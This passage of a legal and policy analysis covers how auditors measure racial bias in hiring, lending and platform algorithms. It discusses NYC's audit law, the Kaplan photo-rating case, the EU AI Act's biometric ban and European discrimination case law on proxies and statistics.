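Under New York City's official guidance, by contrast, auditors of hiring tools may not use inferred or imputed demographic data. The guidance covers Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law lets employers use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and the employer must publish the results. If there is too little data on real applicants, the auditor may use test data but must explain why.

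The city's rule avoids every error described in the previous section, but it leaves out people who do not state their race. The auditor only has to report how many there are. Suppose group A in the first section's example is Black and group B is white, so the model selected 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. Suppose also that 40 of the Black applicants and 80 of the white applicants disclosed their race, and that the model selected 16 and 40 of them, respectively. The published rates would be 40% and 50%, a ratio of 0.8, although the true ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a reader who knows the four-fifths rule would think the tool had narrowly passed.

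Self-reported data is the better choice where most applicants answer, but the case for excluding estimates altogether is weaker, because an auditor could publish both results. A large difference between them would indicate to readers that one is wrong. Employers have an incentive to use whichever method gives the better ratio, which may be why the city wanted a single rule.

### Is inferring race itself discrimination?

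Some critics argue that a company violates discrimination law when it infers people's race to check a model, because it is treating them according to race. This objection is persuasive against some uses of the estimates but weak against using them to measure bias.

Title VII forbids employers to "classify" applicants by race in ways that would deprive them of opportunities, and an audit of past decisions does not deprive anyone of opportunities. It would be odd if a company could lawfully analyse the racial records that federal rules already require employers and mortgage lenders to collect, but not estimates of the same facts. Regulation B's restriction applies to lenders' requests for information, and BISG estimates race from names and addresses that the lender already holds.

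A government that orders companies to test by race, as Colorado proposes, must also satisfy the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Callais* that any use of race in government decisions generally triggers strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored means of serving it. But courts have distinguished collecting statistics from acting on them, and a federal judge in Texas upheld the census questions on race for this reason in *Morales v. Daley* (2000). In *Parents Involved* (2007), a case on school assignments, Justice Anthony Kennedy similarly thought that tracking enrolment and performance by race was unlikely to require strict scrutiny, because it did not lead to different treatment of individual pupils. Kennedy wrote separately, though he cast the deciding vote, and today's Court is more hostile to racial classification than the Court of 2007.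 A testing mandate is probably lawful, but the Supreme Court has not held that it is.

Choosing between models is harder. Suppose a lender tests two models on past applications, finds them equally accurate and picks the one with the smaller racial gap. Race has influenced the choice, but every future applicant faces the same model, which is not given anyone's race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* gives the lender considerable support. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding its exam results, but added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for months and had results to lose, whereas a borrower who has not yet applied has no comparable claim to be scored by a particular model.

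On this view, timing matters a great deal. A company that compares models before using either is in a strong legal position. But if it scores a batch of applicants, dislikes the racial result and rescores them with another model, its position is much like New Haven's. It would then need a strong basis in evidence for believing that the first model exposed it to disparate-impact liability, and an error-prone estimate of race may not provide that evidence. Replacing a model for future applicants falls between these two cases. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), the Second Circuit allowed a city to replace its promotion exam with a new one, even though an officer who had done well on the old exam lost his place on the list.

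The objection would be stronger if a company trained thousands of models and used race estimates to find the one with the smallest gap. A rejected white applicant could then argue that the company chose the model because of race. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended the consideration of applicants' race in university admissions, does not settle this, because the universities had weighed each applicant's race. *Callais* may come closer. It holds that a claimant's alternative map has no value as evidence if race was a criterion in drawing it, and a defendant could say the same of an alternative model found using race estimates. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was interpreting a voting statute in the light of limits on the states, while Title VII expressly allows claimants to propose a less discriminatory practice. Still, a company would be wise to make sure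 it can also justify its chosen model on ordinary business grounds.

The objection succeeds against adjustments to individual decisions. Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids employers to add points to the employment test scores of applicants whom BISG classifies as Black, or to give them a lower pass mark. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly bars lenders from treating an applicant differently because of race. A university that made such adjustments would directly conflict with *Students for Fair Admissions*. Estimation makes the practice harder to defend, since a white applicant whose surname and address led BISG to classify them as Black would benefit, while a Black applicant in a white suburb might not.

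The compensation in the Ally case also depended on individuals' estimated race, and some white borrowers were probably among those offered money. It is easier to defend than a scoring bonus, because remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law is one of the few interests the Supreme Court has accepted as compelling, and the agencies had alleged such discrimination. But if anyone had challenged the payments, the agencies would have had to prove the discrimination, and their proof depended on the same estimates.

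Meta's system is the most difficult case. The adjustment uses no individual's estimated race, if Meta's description is right, but the system changes who sees an advertisement in order to bring the racial make-up of its viewers closer to a target. A year after the settlement, the Supreme Court rejected racial balancing by universities in *Students for Fair Admissions*. That ruling does not directly prohibit Meta's system, because Meta is a private company and nobody is entitled to see a particular advertisement. A court would be much less likely to accept a lender using the same design to adjust loan approvals, because the lender would be granting and refusing people credit to reach a racial target.

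## Race judged from photographs

When an organisation has photographs of people but no record of their race, an auditor can ask others to judge it from the photographs. The EEOC tried this in a lawsuit over credit checks on job applicants and lost, because its expert could not show that the judgements were reliable. Software can now make the same judgements for millions of faces, but the EU has banned some uses of it.

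### Kaplan's credit checks

Kaplan, a company that runs colleges across the United States, found in the early 2000s that some of its financial-aid officers had stolen payments belonging to students. It began checking the credit history of applicants for jobs with access to money or student accounts. An outside firm flagged problems such as bankruptcies and unpaid court judgments, and Kaplan's managers usually decided what to do about them. The EEOC sued in 2010, alleging that the checks violated Title VII because they had a disparate impact on Black applicants. The appeal judges noted that the EEOC ran credit checks on applicants for 84 of its own 97 positions.

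The firm's data did not include race, so the EEOC subpoenaed driving-licence records. Some states sent the applicant's race and others only a photograph. The EEOC's expert, the organisational psychologist Kevin Murphy, showed 891 photographs to five raters, who worked separately and labelled each person African-American, Asian, Hispanic, white or other. Murphy accepted a label if at least four raters agreed on it, but for 11.7% of the photographs they did not. When 15 more photographs arrived, he and two of his staff rated them.

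Murphy had both race and credit results for 1,090 of the 4,670 applicants in the firm's data, 803 of them labelled by race from photographs. Black applicants in this sample failed the credit check more often than white applicants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio excluded his evidence in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kaplan Higher Education Corporation* (2013). Without it, the EEOC could not make a prima facie case, so Judge Patricia Gaughan ruled for Kaplan. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld her decision in *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp* (2014).

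### Why the method failed

Both courts applied the *Daubert* factors for scientific evidence, and Murphy's method failed on all of them. To test the method and estimate its error rate, he could compare his raters' labels with other records for only 57 people. The labels matched state records for 45 of 47 people (95.7%) and Kaplan's personnel software for 8 of 10 (80%). The Sixth Circuit thought 80% unimpressive in a case where a few percentage points could decide liability, and Murphy conceded that 57 cases could not establish reliability. Two errors in 47 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

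Neither court asked whether the errors would widen or narrow the measured gap between Black and white applicants. Errors unrelated to credit history would tend to narrow it, which would help Kaplan. But the EEOC had to show that its evidence was reliable, and it had not shown that the errors were unrelated to credit history.

Nobody had published or peer-reviewed the method. Gaughan also cited earlier cases in which judges had criticised similar studies. In one, teams of three had discarded the photographs they disagreed about, which left Black people overrepresented. Murphy likewise excluded about 100 people. The EEOC relied on *United States v. Alcaraz-Arellano*, which cited a study finding that observers reliably identify Black and white people. Gaughan replied that the same decision called it difficult to tell white from Hispanic people, and that Murphy's raters had five categories to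 choose from. The EEOC's claim compared only Black and white applicants, which weakens her reply, because confusion between white and Hispanic applicants would matter only if it changed who counted as white.

Murphy required four raters to agree on a person's race but gave them no criteria for deciding it. He also let them see applicants' names. Gaughan thought a surname such as Gonzalez might lead raters to classify a doubtful case as "Hispanic", even if the applicant had acquired the name by marriage. She was more troubled that Murphy had rated some of the photographs himself and then analysed the results.

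The EEOC's own guidance weakened its case that visual identification is generally accepted. The agency tells employers to identify an employee's race by sight only if the employee refuses to state it. The EEOC said this rule protects people's dignity and has nothing to do with accuracy, but it offered no evidence that scientists accept visual identification. The Sixth Circuit described the method as "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself".

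### The unrepresentative sample

Gaughan also excluded the evidence because Murphy's sample did not represent the full pool of 4,670 applicants, a problem that would have remained even if every label had been correct. In the sample, 23.8% of applicants failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of the pool, which implies that people who failed were about twice as likely to be in the sample as people who passed. Georgia was also overrepresented, with 19.6% of the sample but 10.1% of the pool, while Wisconsin was underrepresented, with 0.6% of the sample but 7.3% of the pool.

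Oversampling failures can create an apparent violation of the four-fifths rule even when both races are sampled at the same rates. Suppose 220 of 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of 1,000 white applicants fail. The pass rates are 78% and 90%, a ratio of 0.87. An expert then samples everyone who failed and half of those who passed in each group. The Black pass rate in the sample is 390 out of 610, or 64%, and the white rate is 450 out of 550, or 82%. The ratio falls to 0.78. An expert who knows the failure rate in the full pool can correct for this by giving extra weight to the people who passed, but this doesn't correct the uneven mix of states.

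### What *Kaplan* left open

The ruling excluded one expert's untested method but did not hold that photographs can never be evidence of race. The Sixth Circuit considered only whether Gaughan had abused her discretion. Neither court decided whether the credit checks harmed Black applicants or were related to the job. Murphy had repeated his analysis without the people whose race was identified only from photographs, and said he still found a significant disparity. Gaughan refused to consider this version because it came too late, and she doubted that the remaining people were representative.

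An expert could meet most of the courts' objections by using raters who take no part in the analysis, giving them written criteria, and hiding the applicants' names from them. The expert would also need to test the labels on a much larger random sample of applicants who had stated their own race. Kaplan argued that the EEOC should have asked applicants their race instead. The EEOC replied that response rates to telephone surveys differ by race. That is a real problem, but it is less serious if the survey is used only to check the labels. Courts have admitted BISG partly because it had the kind of published research behind it that Murphy's method lacked.

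### How often observers disagree

Self-reported race is the race people give when asked. Perceived race, which some researchers call observed race, is the race others take them to be. The two often differ, more for some groups than for others. *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys* (2025) cites Campbell and Troyer's comparison of how participants in a large US health survey described themselves with how interviewers classified them. People who identified as American Indian were uniquely likely to be misclassified.

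In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), researchers asked people for their first impression of the race of computer-generated faces. Raters were less accurate for Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the race named in the instructions to the image generator, so the generator may have caused some of the errors.

AI models have similar difficulties. All the models tested in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) struggled with Latino and Southeast Asian faces. The researchers used FairFace, a set of face photographs that human annotators had labelled by race, so the scores measure agreement with the annotators. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy on FairFace would therefore not show that its race classifier predicts how applicants would describe themselves. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025),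 AI models that labelled people in web images agreed on "Black" in 33.5% of cases and on "Latino" in only 2.7%. The researchers had found the images by keyword, so these figures depend partly on what the searches returned.

### Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that categorise people individually from their biometric data to infer their race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life. Biometric data includes facial images that software has processed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

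Sex, age and disability are not on the list, so the ban does not stop an auditor from using software to estimate applicants' sex from their photographs. The ban also does not apply to human raters like Murphy's, because it covers only AI systems. The GDPR would still restrict both methods.

An auditor cannot avoid the ban by reporting only totals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), software that estimates people's ethnicity in order to count them still categorises them individually. The auditor therefore has to rely on the exemption for "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images".

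The Act's preamble illustrates this exemption with sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is very different from labelling people by race. The Commission reads the exemption more broadly, explaining that developers may need to label data by protected characteristics so that all groups are fairly represented, since an algorithm trained on biased data may discriminate. One of its examples is labelling biometric data so that a recruitment algorithm does not invite fewer members of an ethnic group to interviews. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also says in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban does not cover labelling to reduce bias in training data.

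Labelling a test set to measure bias probably falls within the exemption too. The word "any" does not limit the exemption to training data, and a developer who labels test images to compare error rates between groups is also trying to prevent discrimination. But the guidelines discuss training data and give no example of a test set. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

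The exemption fits best when the system under test works on images. The developer of a face-recognition entry gate might use software to label a lawfully acquired set of 10,000 portraits by race, then check whether the gate rejects some groups more often. This is labelling a biometric dataset in the ordinary sense. An employer that runs the same software on job applicants' profile photographs to audit a CV-scoring model has a weaker claim to the exemption. The photographs may count as a dataset, but the model never uses them, and the employer is inferring the race of identifiable applicants. If the software labels each new applicant as they apply, the exemption is even harder to invoke.

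The Act also excludes testing of an AI system before its release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This exclusion may help the gate's developer, but not an employer auditing a model already in use. It is unclear whether it covers a race classifier that the developer bought from another company, since that product is already on the market.

A use that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful. If a system that uses biometric data to categorise people by sensitive characteristics is not prohibited, the Commission classes it as high-risk, which brings further duties. Race labels are also special-category data under the GDPR, so the auditor needs a separate legal ground for creating them, such as Article 4a. The Future of Privacy Forum says regulators still need to explain how the ban fits with the GDPR's exceptions.

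Labelling skin tone is a safer option. The Commission says a system that categorises people by skin colour, without inferring race, is not prohibited. According to *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), Buolamwini and Gebru used skin tone in their audit of face-analysis software because race is hard to judge from an image. But a skin-tone test cannot detect bias against ethnic minorities who look much like the majority.

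### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

The rental platform Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, with the racial-justice organisation Color Of Change, to measure whether US guests of different perceived races can book equally easily. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outside partner receives guests' first names and profile photographs and records the race it perceives. Airbnb requires that people make these judgements. It ruled out facial-analysis algorithms because it thought they needed more scrutiny from civil-rights and privacy groups, and it found BISG too inaccurate in preliminary research.

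Airbnb first removes guests' account details and groups the booking records so that at least five guests, for example, have identical figures for accepted and rejected requests. It encrypts the names and photographs so that only the partner can read them. If the returned labels show that everyone in a group was perceived as white, for example, they would reveal the label of anyone known to be in it, so the system changes a label at random. In simulations with minimum group sizes of five or ten, these protections increased the smallest effect that Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%, which larger samples could offset. Guests can also opt out, according to Airbnb's help page.

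Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares the share of attempted bookings that succeeded in 2021 and 2023. The last column is calculated from the update's figures.

| Year | Perceived Black | Perceived white | Gap | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 points | 1.46 |
| 2023 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 1.4 points | 1.37 |

Guests perceived as Black were still 37% more likely than guests perceived as white to have a booking fail, down from 46%. Airbnb emphasises that the percentage-point gap nearly halved, but failed bookings also became rarer for everyone.

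Hosts' reactions to photographs explain only part of the gap. Around 2018, Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking, which removed about a fifth of the gap at the time. Airbnb also found that guests perceived as Black had fewer reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking.

### When perceived race is the better measure

Perceived race is the better measure when the auditor wants to know how people react to someone's apparent race. Suppose 100 guests identify as Hispanic, and hosts perceive 60 of them as Hispanic and 40 as white. Hosts perceive all the guests who identify as white as white. They accept 80% of the guests they perceive as Hispanic and 90% of those they perceive as white, and this 10-point gap measures the hosts' behaviour. By self-reported race, hosts accept 84% of Hispanic guests and 90% of white guests, and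 this 6-point gap measures how Hispanic guests fare overall.

To measure the hosts' behaviour, raters need to see what the hosts saw. Airbnb's raters see a guest's photograph and first name, but hosts now see only the first name before deciding. Some guests may therefore look Black to the raters even though the host saw nothing that indicated their race. For these guests, the label is better understood as an estimate of race than as a record of what the host perceived.

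Perceived race is the only kind available for computer-generated portraits, because the people in them do not exist and cannot report their own race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label such portraits by apparent race and compared the results with census figures. Of the three image generators they tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people who looked white the most.

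Self-reported race is usually a better measure than race judged from photographs when a system never sees or hears the applicant. The firm that ran Kaplan's credit checks worked from financial records and did not report race, so a check could disadvantage a Black applicant even if no one at the firm perceived them as Black. Other people's perceptions may have affected an applicant's earlier jobs and loans, and so their credit history, but a rater cannot reconstruct those perceptions from a licence photograph years later. A disparate-impact claim also usually concerns how members of a protected group fare, including those whom a rater would put in another group. A claimant who relies on perceived race should therefore expect to have to show how closely it matches self-reported race.

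## Proxies and statistics in European discrimination cases

European claimants usually argue that one of the criteria in the rule that harmed them, such as a district or a country of birth, is a proxy for a protected attribute. If the court agrees, it may find discrimination with little or no statistical evidence. Claimants seldom estimate anyone's race from a surname or a photograph.

How closely a proxy is linked to a protected characteristic also affects which defences are available. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. Only women can be pregnant, so the EU's Court of Justice treated the refusal as direct sex discrimination, which a defendant can justify only under narrow exceptions in the legislation. Where the link is looser, the claim is usually for indirect discrimination, which is easier to justify. Ethnicity is the most difficult case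 because hardly any criterion is tied to one ethnic group as closely as pregnancy is tied to sex.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, and those courts then apply its answer to the facts. The Court therefore often explains what the national judge may infer from the evidence without deciding who wins.

### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

In 1999 and 2000 the Bulgarian electricity distributor CHEZ put the meters in Gizdova mahala, a district of Dupnitsa, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres, usually on the customer's own property. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, believed that CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. She complained that CHEZ had raised the meters because most of the residents were Roma.

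In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union identified several facts that could support a presumption of direct discrimination, although nobody had figures for the ethnic make-up of the district concerned. Both sides agreed that CHEZ raised electricity meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases, CHEZ had blamed most meter tampering on Roma people. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of tampering, CHEZ produced none and called it common knowledge. CHEZ had also raised every meter in the district, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. If the Bulgarian court presumed discrimination from these facts, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

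Even without an ethnic motive, the practice could be indirect discrimination. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious, as long as it particularly affects people of a given ethnic origin. A practice confined to mainly Roma districts was liable to affect Roma people "in considerably greater proportions".

That inference is sound even without a census. If a company applies a rule to everyone in one district and nobody else in the town, then

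Roma rate ÷ rate for others = [ *d* / (1 − *d*) ] ÷ [ *t* / (1 − *t*) ]

where each rate is the share of that group whom the rule affects, *d* is the Roma share of the district's population and *t* is the Roma share of the whole town's. If Roma people are a majority in the district and a minority in the town, the result must be greater than 1. With shares of 60% and 10%, for example, Roma residents would be 13.5 times as likely as others to have a raised meter. A judge who knows only which group is the majority in each place can be sure of the direction of the disparity, though not of its size.

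The calculation works because CHEZ treated everyone in the district alike. If a credit model scored neighbours differently, an auditor who knew only the make-up of each district would miss any disparity between them. Weighting by BISG probabilities also misses such disparities.

Nikolova told the Court that she was not Roma. The Court held that the directive also protects people who suffer a disadvantage alongside the group a measure is aimed at. A loan applicant who gets a lower score from a model because of the neighbours' ethnicity could therefore have a claim without sharing that ethnicity, and would not have to prove their own.

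The Bulgarian court still had to consider whether CHEZ could justify the practice. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) indicated that raising the meters seemed disproportionate even if people in the district had abused them.

### A birthplace on a driving licence

Two years later, a lender won a case over its use of country of birth, which many people would consider an obvious input proxy. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen since 2000 who was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his Danish-born partner for a loan to buy a used car. The lender, Jyske Finans, saw his birthplace on his driving licence and asked for a copy of his passport or residence permit, as it did for anyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. It asked his partner for nothing more. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation for indirect discrimination,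 and a district court upheld the award.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017). It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including language, religion and cultural background, and that country of birth alone cannot establish it. It added that a court cannot presume that each country has only one ethnic group. Bosnia, for example, has three large ones.

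The Court's reasoning on indirect discrimination is weaker. A criterion can disadvantage a group without identifying its members, as Alabama's height limit did with women. If 1% of a lender's ethnically Danish applicants and 60% of its Bosniak applicants were born outside Europe's free-trade countries, a Bosniak applicant would be 60 times as likely as an ethnically Danish one to need extra documents under a rule like Jyske Finans's. Yet the Court rejected the argument that the rule was generally more likely to affect people of a given ethnicity, and required a "specific concrete comparison".

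The ruling may be narrower than it looks. The Court noted that the Danish bodies had relied only on Huskic's country of birth, so a claimant with figures like these might have succeeded. But the Court did not say so, and lenders could reasonably conclude that birthplace was a safe criterion.

### Denmark's "non-Western" residents

The Court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing. Danish law treats a housing estate as vulnerable if it meets at least two of four criteria concerning employment, criminal convictions, education and income. The estate becomes a "transformation area" if, for five years, "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of its residents. The landlord and municipality must then plan to reduce family public housing to at most 40% of the homes there by 2030, which can mean ending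 tenants' leases. An estate that met all four criteria would still need no plan if only 49% of its residents were in that group.

Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse, met all four criteria, and 55.6% of its residents were non-Western. In 2019, one of its landlords decided to sell 136 homes to a private buyer. Tenants in Slagelse challenged the termination of their leases, and tenants in Copenhagen challenged the minister's approval of the plan for their own estate (EU Law Analysis, 2026).

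Denmark's "non-Western" category combines a person's country of birth with their parents' countries of birth and citizenship. The United States, Australia and all EU countries count as Western, but most other countries do not. In *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that each criterion was neutral on its own but held that the combination might still be ethnic. This was so even though the category covered many ethnic groups, since otherwise a measure that harmed several groups would escape the directive. The Court cited *Feryn* (2008), in which a Belgian employer had said publicly that he would not hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for immigrants in general. The Danish judges could also consider the documents behind the law, including a paper in which the government blamed "parallel societies" on people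 of non-Western background.

The Court left the outcome to the Danish judges. According to *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025), the law discriminates directly if lawmakers based it on the ethnic origin of most residents of these estates and it treats all the residents worse than people on comparable estates. The Court explained in its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), that a greater risk of losing one's home can be worse treatment. The tenants therefore did not need to show that landlords chose non-Western households for eviction.

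Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general who advised the Court, had gone further and called the law direct discrimination. According to Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, she reasoned that people in the non-Western category shared no ethnicity but were united by the Danish lawmakers' belief that they lacked the characteristics of "Westerners". The commentary also describes the judgment as a hopefully definitive departure from *Jyske Finans*.

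The Court later cited *Jyske Finans* with approval for the principle that birthplace alone does not establish ethnicity. But it abandoned the requirement that indirect discrimination disadvantage one particular ethnic group, which had made Huskic's case much harder. A lender that asks only about birthplace can still cite the 2017 ruling, but one whose model combines birthplace, citizenship and parents' origins is now in a much weaker position.

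Denmark's statistical office devised the Western and non-Western categories, and auditors in the Netherlands used similar official statistics to test a student-finance fraud check. The ruling helps people who measure bias this way, since a defendant can no longer dismiss such statistics merely because a category covers many ethnic groups. Auditors should still explain why the category is a good proxy for ethnicity in their case, especially if it uses only country of birth. The same information may also be special-category data under data-protection rulings on inferred sensitive data.

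### Liable to disadvantage

Once a claimant has connected a rule to a protected group, the court must decide whether the rule puts that group at a disadvantage. In some cases a judge can infer this from the rule itself. John O'Flynn, an Irishman who had worked in the United Kingdom, buried his son in Ireland. The British authorities refused him a funeral payment because the payments covered only funerals held in the UK. They argued that he had to show that a substantially smaller share of migrant workers than of British workers met this condition.

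The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *John O'Flynn v Adjudication Officer* (1996). A condition is indirectly discriminatory if it is "intrinsically liable" to affect migrant workers more and may therefore put them at a particular disadvantage, unless the authorities can justify it. The Court did not need statistics on funerals, because migrant workers are plainly more likely than others to bury a relative abroad.

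*O'Flynn* concerned nationality and the free movement of workers, but the European Commission drew on it when proposing the Race Equality Directive. This helps to explain why the directive covers a rule that "would put" people at a disadvantage. The standard suits AI systems whose relevant rules are known. If an employer admits that its hiring model deducts points for a foreign degree, a judge could infer that the deduction will mostly affect people with a migrant background. The judge could not draw such an inference if the employer disclosed only a final score, because the rule would be unknown.

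### When courts weigh the figures

Claimants can also rely on statistics, which are sometimes almost the only evidence they have. *Seymour-Smith* is the leading case on how large a statistical gap must be. It concerned a British rule that protected most employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The High Court's 1995 ruling in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another* gives the figures for 1985.

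| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' service or more | 77.4% | 68.9% | 0.89 |
| Less than two years' service | 22.6% | 31.1% | 1.38 |

The gap looks small when comparing the shares of men and women who qualified and larger when comparing the shares who did not, as with the tenant-screening figures in *CoreLogic*. The Court of Justice ruled in February 1999 that the main comparison should be between the proportions of men and women who met the requirement. It asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women did so, and thought the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted and stayed fairly constant over a long period.

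The second test mattered when the case returned to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In 2000 a majority held that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the government won because it had justified the rule. A ratio of 0.89 would have passed the four-fifths rule. An employer that checks its hiring model every month could face a similar problem, because a modest gap in every report may be better evidence than a large gap in one.

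In the Danish housing case, the Court of Justice repeated that judges must decide whether statistics are reliable and significant, and whether they reflect only chance or a short-term effect. It did not set a minimum ratio or sample size, so national courts could reach different conclusions on the same evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights rather than EU law, accepted much rougher figures in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma pupils from Ostrava complained that the authorities had placed them in special schools for children with learning difficulties. No official figures on pupils' ethnicity existed, so the claimants collected estimates from head teachers. By these estimates, 50.3% of Roma pupils attended special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils.

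The Czech government objected that the head teachers had relied on their own opinions about who was Roma. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable but thought they revealed a clear trend. The government had offered no better statistics to rebut it, and the court found discrimination without examining each child's placement. The head teachers' labels were measurement proxies much like the labels the EEOC's raters gave to photographs, and nobody had tested them properly either. But a gap this large could remain despite many labelling errors if the head teachers had not let a pupil's type of school influence their judgement. In *Kaplan*, by contrast, a few percentage points could have decided the case.

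### When the defendant holds the data

EU case law gives claimants some help when only the employer has the figures. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish manufacturer paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated the supplements. Men in the relevant grades earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that where a pay system completely lacks transparency and a woman shows a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

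*Danfoss* is probably the closest older precedent for an opaque AI score. Unlike US law in most cases, it does not require the claimant to identify which criterion caused the gap. But the Danish union could calculate the 6.85% pay gap because everyone knew which employees were women. A claimant alleging ethnic bias would first have to find a way to calculate an equivalent gap.

If the employer refuses to disclose information, the claimant has a weaker remedy. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, twice applied to a German company for the same kind of job and was never invited to an interview. She asked to see the file of the person hired. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that EU discrimination law gave her no right to this information, but that a judge could take into account a refusal to disclose anything at all, along with the company's acceptance that she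 was qualified and its failure to interview her. The German courts still rejected her claim in 2013. The Court of Justice repeated the rule in *CHEZ* and added that national judges must make sure a defendant's refusal does not defeat the purpose of the directive.

Austrian law let universities keep part-time staff on successive fixed-term contracts for eight years, compared with six for full-time staff. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a researcher in Vienna argued that this disadvantaged women. The Court of Justice held that if a claimant cannot obtain specific figures on the affected workers, or can do so only with difficulty, general figures on the labour market can be enough to make a prima facie case.

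As in the US cases, people in the labour market may then differ from those the rule affects. This is a less serious problem for a claimant in Europe, because the employer must answer the general figures once the burden of proof has shifted. In the AI cases of most concern, however, the employer may have no ethnicity data to disclose, partly because Article 9 of the GDPR discourages collecting it. *Meister* concerned information that the company had and withheld, so it does not establish that a judge can hold missing data against an employer, as the judge in *CoreLogic* was willing to do.

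### Decisions on algorithms

The first prominent European ruling on discrimination by an algorithm used no statistics. Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times, and riders with higher scores could book shifts before others. A rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead lost points, whatever the reason. Three trade unions sued, arguing that the system penalised riders who went on strike.

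The court in Bologna agreed on 31 December 2020. It treated union activity as a form of belief, which Italian discrimination law protects, and inferred the disadvantage from the scoring rule, much as the Court of Justice had done in *O'Flynn*. That inference depended on knowing that riders lost points for missed shifts. No one showed how many strikers had lost shifts, and no expert examined the software. Deliveroo had not explained the details of the system, and the judge noted that the system could disregard some absences, such as those caused by a fault in the app. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000.

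The evidence against Meta came from an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness. The group bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex, then used Meta's own reports to see who received them. Facebook showed advertisements for mechanic jobs mostly to men and advertisements for some typically female jobs mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect sex discrimination, and France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion in October.

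The experiment did not need to estimate group membership, because Facebook already held data on users' sex and reported the totals to advertisers. An outsider could not repeat it for ethnicity, because Meta does not give advertisers that breakdown. The experiment also tested the system directly instead of relying on national figures. Meta could still argue that users' behaviour or competition from other advertisers had caused the imbalance, but under the European test it would have to prove that the practice was justified. Neither body's decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

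*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) rests on a different duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged the police's use of live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The English Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the duty because they had never checked, themselves or through an independent body, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

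Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the judges said there was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential. A police officer looked at the people whom the software matched, but the system deleted the data on everyone else, so nobody could compare error rates between groups. CoreLogic's records had a similar gap, but in *Bridges* the missing data counted against the police. The duty applies only to bodies carrying out public functions, so a private employer could not lose a case on this ground.

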